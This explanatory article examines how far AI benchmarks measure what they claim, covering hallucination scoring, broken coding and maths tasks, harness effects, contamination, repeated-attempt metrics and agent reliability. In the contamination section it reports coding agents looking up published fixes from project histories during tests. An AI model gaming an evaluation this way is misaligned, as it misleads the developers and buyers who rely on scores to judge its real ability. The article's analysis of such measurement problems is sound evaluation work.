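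The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* connects HalluHard with the argument about incentives. Kimi-K2-thinking and GLM-4.7-thinking, two open models that are usually competitive on other benchmarks, had average hallucination rates of 80.1% and 77.1%. The journalist suspects that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. Neither model had web search, so the fair comparison is with other models working from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 60.0% without web search.

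### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis runs one of the few widely followed tests that subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers. It runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model has as many wrong answers as right ones. This amounts to an error penalty of 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

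By these definitions, system A has a net score of 56 and B has 54. A's hallucination rate is 100%, because it never abstains and so gives a wrong answer to every question it doesn't get right. B's is 30/430, or 7%. These rates are easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong, which is only 22% for A and 5% for B.

Each of the three figures had a different leader on 1 November 2026:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
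|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, which means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. A penalty of about half a point corresponds to a user who would act on an answer that is only 35% likely to be right.

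Scores have risen a great deal since the first version, when the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Version 1.1 dropped the easiest questions, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a system that abstains on every question has a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results of early September 2026, which still used the first version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a very small model and was not among the leaders in accuracy or net score.

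Artificial Analysis therefore combines the rate with accuracy in its Intelligence Index. According to its methodology, a model can earn up to 10 index points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations. System A would earn 7.8 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations. B would earn 5.7 and 4.7, for a total of 10.4, and would beat A despite its lower net score. But a system that always abstained would earn 5 points, as many as one that answered every question and got half of them right. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with a weight of 10%, on which only right answers count and wrong guesses still lose no points.

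## Whether a benchmark measures the task it stands for

A company that wants an AI agent to repair its software will probably start with public scores. Suppose an agent has repaired 450 of the 500 faults in a benchmark, or 90%. The company would like to conclude that the agent will repair about 90% of its own faults, but this follows only under five conditions:

1. The benchmark's problems and tests are correct.
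2. Its faults resemble the company's in kind and difficulty.
3. A repair that passes the tests is one the company would accept.
4. The agent had the same tools, time and help in the test as it will have at the company.
5. The agent had not already seen the answers.

A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score reflects the ability it is named after, and it falls as more of these conditions fail. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, trace the idea to psychological testing, where nobody can measure a trait such as personality directly. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but want a clearer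 argument from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

### Broken problems in coding and mathematics

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. The model must change the code without seeing the tests. The change passes if it fixes what the new tests check and breaks nothing that worked before. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version.

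OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one description asked for a diagramming tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave this function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one.

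The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the slow progress would be weak evidence about the models' ability. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by solutions it had seen in training. A score near 80% therefore reflected a mixture of programming skill, memorized solutions and lucky guesses about unstated requirements.

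OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later also audited it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these tasks and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

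If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests were too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the entire set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that were too easy to pass.

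Mathematical benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the whole set, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These made up 42% of the original 350. Scores on the old version had understated what the models could do.

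### Which tasks get into a benchmark

Even if every problem in a benchmark is correct, the set may be a poor sample of the job. In the part of SWE-bench Verified covered by METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average, while the changes in an earlier METR study averaged over 500. An agent that succeeds on 90% of small repairs and 30% of large ones will succeed on 60% of a company's repairs if half of them are large.

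Benchmark builders often use problems that are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Automatic scoring also restricts the sample to tasks that someone can write tests for. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used only software issues whose original authors had written tests. It warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than most programming work.

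### Automatic tests against project maintainers

In that 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing submission usable. The maintainers who had done the tasks themselves took an average of 1.3 hours.

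METR's staff don't decide which changes these projects accept, so in 2026 METR repeated the comparison with four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

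Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had style problems, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

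The result also depends on a company's review process and standards. METR gave each agent one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Both projects in the 2025 study were large and mature with strict standards, and METR expects that agents might do better where documentation and style matter less. Code that is unacceptable in a library that thousands of other programs depend on could be acceptable in an internal tool.

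METR's finding that the tests are too lenient seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many are too strict. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work. The difference may be partly because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. A change can also fail an unfair test and still deserve rejection for another reason. With only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with the tests rejecting valid work on up to about 19% of issues. A benchmark can be too lenient in some places and too strict in others, and these errors don't cancel out for a user who needs to know which individual changes to trust.

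### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on both finishing and using few actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes it information and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with another.

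ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must select which notes to carry forward to the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

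| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred conditions, 34 points above its best score in the standard conditions. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

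The 99.9% score is more useful to a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own context features, and the 62.7% score to one that plans to switch between several makers' models in one simple piece of software. ARC Prize now reports both. It doesn't claim that either result proves general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside a benchmark.

The conditions matter most when people compare models. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was between 7.8% and 62.7%. OpenAI had already objected that the standard conditions understated Sol's ability. In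 July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

Pan and colleagues apply a stricter rule from reliability engineering and require evidence from the exact configuration people will use. If a company changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to document the change and retest the affected parts. By this rule, neither of Astra's scores would support a claim about a company's own agent unless that agent had the same harness.

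### Answers the model has already seen

A model that has memorized a published fix can pass a test without being able to repair a new bug. Researchers call this contamination. To check the SWE-bench Verified benchmark for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the fix or details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the description and the changed code, including the line numbers.

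Contamination also makes it easier to pass unfair tests. The tests for one problem in Django, a framework for building websites, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1. A better programmer who didn't know about the parameter could have fixed the fault described and still failed the tests.

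An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to a blog post by the company Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

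The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without them. The lower score is still a better guide to everyday use, because when a company finds a new fault, there is no published fix to look up.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret reduces contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Most of FrontierMath is private, although OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders hold some questions back and compare results on the held-back and public questions. When other researchers wrote new questions similar to GSM8K's, models scored markedly lower on them, which suggests that the models had partly relied on memory for their original scores.

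### Two reviews of benchmarks

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced benchmarks and answered the same questions about each one.

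| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The low figure for statistics matters when models' scores are close, because a score of 80% on a random sample of 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its percentages are also approximate, since a single expert assessed most of the papers, and when two experts read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was about 0.52.

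In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined how likely a benchmark is to mislead someone making a decision, such as whether a model is safe to use for a particular purpose. They compiled 57 ways a benchmark can fail, and 196 measures against those failures, from the documents of 26 benchmarks. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, calculates the risk of each failure by multiplying its severity by its likelihood.

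Developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, for a risk of 0.8. If the benchmark's owners limit the number of runs, the likelihood falls to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, so the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up such points under five headings, including correctness, comprehensiveness and longevity, and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

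AILuminate, a safety benchmark, had the highest average score, 74, while GSM8K scored 31. Only AILuminate and the private version of an earlier ARC-AGI test scored above 30 for longevity. Most of the others had public questions, which helps researchers reproduce each other's work but also lets developers train models on the questions. Sixteen of the benchmarks had no measures to address the risk that their task was too broad for their questions to cover.

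BenchRisk's points depend on expert estimates of severity and likelihood, and at least one of the researchers had also worked on AILuminate. When five of the researchers scored one benchmark separately, their agreement beyond chance was 0.53. BenchRisk measures the precautions a benchmark takes, and a benchmark that takes few may still happen to predict a model's performance well. The score is therefore more useful to a buyer as a checklist than as proof that one benchmark is valid and another isn't.

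### When a flawed benchmark still ranks systems correctly

A defender of benchmarks can reply that most people use them to compare systems, and that a flawed test can do this well. For example, a bathroom scale that shows every weight 10% too low still identifies the heavier of two people. In discussing its own study, METR similarly says that it does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

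The reply holds if the flaws affect all systems equally. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and two systems solve 90% and 80% of the sound ones. They will score 63% and 56%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to seven, so chance can more easily reverse the order. FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores for all systems but left the rankings broadly similar.

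A benchmark's flaws can change the ranking of two systems if they favour one of them. If the weaker system has seen the solutions to half of the broken tasks, it scores 71% and overtakes the better one, which still scores 63%. The scoring method can also change the ranking. METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, a difference that automatic tests do not detect.

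A ranking may also be correct for a task other than the one it is used to judge. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on its general index of capabilities and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering index, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so a company that picked its coding agent by the general index would choose the model that scored lower on software engineering.

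Even a perfect ranking of agents doesn't show whether a company should use the best one. Suppose two agents pass the tests on 80% and 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing changes from each. The first agent is better on both test results and accepted changes. But out of 100 tasks, it produces 40 changes worth merging, 40 that pass the tests but should be rejected, and 20 that fail the tests. A company that merges every passing change would merge the 40 that should be rejected. A company whose programmers review each change might still find the agent useful if reviewing and correcting its work takes them less time than doing the work themselves.

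## Right once, right on average or right every time

The tests in the previous section mostly counted one attempt at each task. But an agent can complete a task once and fail at it the next time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Anyone who runs the same task several times has to decide how to count mixed results.

### Three ways to count repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

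pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A test's overall score is the average over its tasks. Three agents with the same pass@1 can have very different scores on the other two measures:

| Agent's chance of success | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | **99.99%** | 65.6% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 99.92% | 70.5% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | **90%** |

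A programmer with a good set of tests could run the first agent four times and keep a version that works. Pass@4 is the right measure for her because she can recognise a success. Someone who asks for a date four times and gets two different answers can't tell which is right, so a high pass@4 is of little use to him. A firm that sends out an agent's work unchecked would prefer the third agent, which always fails on the same tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) adds that retries may be undesirable even when they work, since a long task can use a lot of time and computing power.

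Agents with the same pass^k score can have different average success rates, because the score also depends on how much the chance of success varies between tasks. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports. Its average chance of success on one attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails on the other questions, to about 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

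Real results tend to fall between these extremes. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 22.1% over 119 positions. If every position had been equally hard, its pass@3 would have been about 53% and its pass^3 about 1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, so some positions were much easier for the model than others.

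### Estimating from a few attempts

Testers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of attempts. The standard estimator for pass^4 takes every possible set of four attempts and counts the share in which all four succeeded. If a model succeeds on 5 attempts out of 6, there are 15 such sets, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 33%. Estimating p as 5/6 and pass^4 as (5/6)⁴ gives 48%, but this method overstates pass^4 on average.

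A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of reliability. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt with no failures in a small sample may still have a failure rate above zero. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Repeating each task also does little to show how an agent would perform on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu treat a benchmark's M tasks as a random sample from a larger population and run each one N times. The variance of the average success rate is then

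(τ² + w/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p). Take the second agent in the table above, which always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. On a sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of its average is 3 percentage points with one attempt per task and 1.7 with four. It never falls below 1 point, however many attempts the tester pays for, because the sample might contain too many easy tasks. Nor can more attempts correct a benchmark whose tasks are unrepresentative.

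Estimating pass^k requires particularly large samples when success on every attempt is rare. In the Chinese chess study, random samples of ten from the 119 positions gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a pass^3 of zero about half the time.

### Jobs with many steps

A job with many steps is like pass^k because every step has to succeed. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of jobs without an error. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can fail most multi-step tasks. If steps are independent, a model fails more than half of tasks once they reach 17 steps at 96% accuracy per step, or 35 steps at 98%.

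But steps are often not independent. An agent that misreads a customer's request at the start may get all the later steps wrong too. Its errors are then concentrated in fewer jobs, so more jobs are free of errors. If each of the 20 steps has an average success rate of 99%, the share of flawless jobs can range from 80%, when no job contains more than one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same 1% of jobs. Assuming independence gives a result near the bottom of that range.

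The 99% may be wrong if it comes from testing each step separately, because by step 20 an agent has a long record of earlier work to keep track of. If its success rate is 99% for the first ten steps but 97% for the last ten, it completes about 67% of jobs without an error. But an agent can sometimes repair its mistakes. Suppose it checks every step, catches nine errors in ten and redoes those steps with the usual 99% success rate. It would then complete about 98% of jobs. A company can measure the completion rate directly by testing the agent on whole jobs.

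### Humanity's First Exam

People seldom repeat a question in the same words, so some researchers vary the wording as well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting whether a model answers all paraphrases of a question correctly, how many it gets right on average, and whether it gets any right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded the school mathematics problems in GSM8K in many ways. The median model answered 93.8% of the problems correctly in their original wording, but it got at least one rewording wrong for 18% of those.

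In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines repetition with variation. It has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt is a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same.

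The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 right answers in a row. Faisal reports that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. Multiplying the standard estimates for the four prompts would give an estimate for the family. One wrong answer among the 24 would then reduce the family's score from 1 to 1/3, and two wrong answers to different prompts would reduce it to 1/9. Rojas reports that the researchers estimated the uncertainty of the overall score by resampling whole families at random 10,000 times. Keeping families together makes sense because a model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail related prompts.

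Of the 18 models tested, the top five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and solved every family at least once. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1.

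Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its chance of a right answer had been 97.8% on every prompt, it would have given 16 right answers in a row for only 70% of families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated on a small number of prompts rather than scattered over all of them, so a user could in principle learn to avoid the kinds of question that Astra fails.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. The average image prompt thus produced at least about twice as many errors as the average text prompt. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

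### Easy questions that models had already failed

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, all current in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers judged that a failure would look absurd. Because the prompts were selected this way, the best model's 7.6% failure rate does not show how often it fails on easy questions in general.

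A made-up example shows how much the first filter can raise the failure rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 candidate questions, each of the five models has a 99.9% chance of correctly answering each of 950 easier ones and a 95% chance on each of the 50 harder ones. The panel gives 20 answers to each question, so the filter keeps about 19 of the easier questions and 32 of the harder ones. The models' average failure rate is about 0.35% on all the candidates and 3.2% on the questions that remain, roughly nine times as high.

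The filter also complicates the claim in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months. Some seed prompts probably got in because a model happened to make a rare mistake, and these would look easier on a second test even if the models stayed the same. But this could explain only part of the progress, and newer models may well be better at the tasks.

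Benchmark builders have a good reason to filter this way. A test on which every model scores 100% can't help anyone choose between them, and the exam does separate models that differ by less than two points on pass@1. The comparison may not be perfectly even, because four of the five models on the panel came from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam may therefore contain more questions on which Google's and Anthropic's models are weak. The published scores can't show whether this contributed to Astra's lead.

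Faisal reports that four human raters answered 90.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and that at least three of them got every seed in the final set right. The raters' score should be compared with Astra's 97.8%, not its 92.4%. On a single attempt, the best models outscored the raters on questions chosen because they are easy for people.

### Twelve measures for agents

Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that take many actions, using their twelve metrics for the four dimensions of reliability named in the first section:

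| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much success, the types of action, their order, and the resources used vary between identical runs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after tool faults, changes in data format or rewordings of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether stated confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score |
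| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of its instructions.

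The main finding is that agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents handled faulty tools well but varied widely in how they handled reworded prompts. They tended to take the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the agents became no better at telling their successes from their failures.

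The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging can hide rare disasters. By their formula, an agent that does the most serious kind of damage in 1% of runs and is harmless in the rest scores 0.99 for safety. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average to 0.85. They therefore keep safety separate and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

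### An agent that always fails

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over the five runs. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

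| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **1** | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 65.6% |
| 100% | **1** | **100%** |

When consistency is measured separately from success, an agent that always fails a task gets full marks for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents with 60% accuracy. One always completes the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of completing each task. A developer can find the tasks the first agent fails and either fix the agent or keep it away from them, but can't plan around the second agent's failures. They also imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. Customers with identical claims would get different decisions, which could harm the airline's reputation and expose it to legal action.

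Rabanser and colleagues agree that separate measures would be redundant for an agent that is always right, since it would also always be consistent. They point out that current agents are far from that level of accuracy. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would be of little use.

The formula affects the headline finding. If an agent improves from a 10% chance of success on every task to a 50% chance, its outcome consistency falls to zero, even though it has become more useful and its pass^4 has risen. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs, but a small model that fails a hard task every time also gets the maximum consistency score. Outcome consistency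 makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Another two ninths come from resistance to tool faults and format changes, where most models were already near the maximum. So a third of the overall score came from measures that could fall as agents improved or had little room to rise.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) counted repeated successes and found a different pattern. Agents tried to find the root cause of a fault in each case three times, first with a weaker language model, Luna, and then with a stronger one, Sol. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points with Sol. The share solved on some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time must have risen by at least 26 points. The paper concludes that a stronger model "mainly buys reliability". It covers only two models and one kind of task, so it doesn't refute the broader finding,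 but it shows that a stronger model can be much more dependable.

Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever they could. Agents in use often run at higher temperatures, so the results may overstate how consistent agents are in use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra. In late November 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* on the project's website still gave the same conclusions and had no results for newer models.

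### The same question every day

Five runs in one afternoon can't reveal changes from day to day. *GardenBench* (2026) puts the same prompts to the same models at the same time each day, and a full run costs less than $50. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions about public life every day for ten weeks.

They judged the answers by five criteria:

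- factuality, which covers accuracy and fair use of the evidence;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness, including whether a model recognises that its information may be out of date;
- consistency over time and between wordings;
- civic responsibility, such as balance on democratic questions.

Consistency and timeliness can conflict. If the rules on voter ID change, a chatbot that repeats last month's answer is consistent but wrong. Full Fact needs the timeliness criterion to catch this error, and someone has to keep the benchmark answers up to date.

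For the first report, staff hand-annotated repeated answers to 22 questions on topics from simple facts to asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

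The report uses only 22 questions, all chosen by the fact-checkers, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are among the questions people ask. Repeating the questions daily gives many more answers, but only on the same 22 topics.

Pass^k would be a harsh standard for this kind of use. A chatbot with an independent 95% chance of being right each day has less than a 3% chance of being right on all 70 days, but a voter who asks once about voter ID has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. If 100,000 people ask on different days, about 5,000 will be misinformed, and that number depends only on the chatbot's average accuracy. Timing matters when many people ask at once. A wrong answer on the day before an election would mislead far more voters than the same answer in a quiet week, though a daily test would count one bad day in either case.

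## Acceptance thresholds and the cost of errors

A voter helpline that wanted to use such a chatbot would need two acceptance thresholds. Staff would need one for how confident the chatbot must be in an answer before they pass it on, and managers would need one for how rarely it must be wrong overall before they install it. Both thresholds depend on the consequences of mistakes, but the managers need far more evidence than the staff do.

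### When to act on one output

Suppose a water company's program analyzes sound from the pipes under a street and estimates the probability p that one of them is leaking. Digging up an intact pipe wastes £1,000, the cost of a false positive (C_FP). Missing a leak costs £9,000 in lost water and damage, the cost of a false negative (C_FN). The comparison leaves out the cost of repairs because the company has to repair a real leak sooner or later.

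If the company digs, it expects to lose (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, it expects to lose p × C_FN. Digging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which means when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With these costs, the threshold is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. It would be 0.5 if both mistakes cost the same, and 0.9 if a needless dig cost nine times as much as a missed leak. The same calculation gives the error penalties used in tests.

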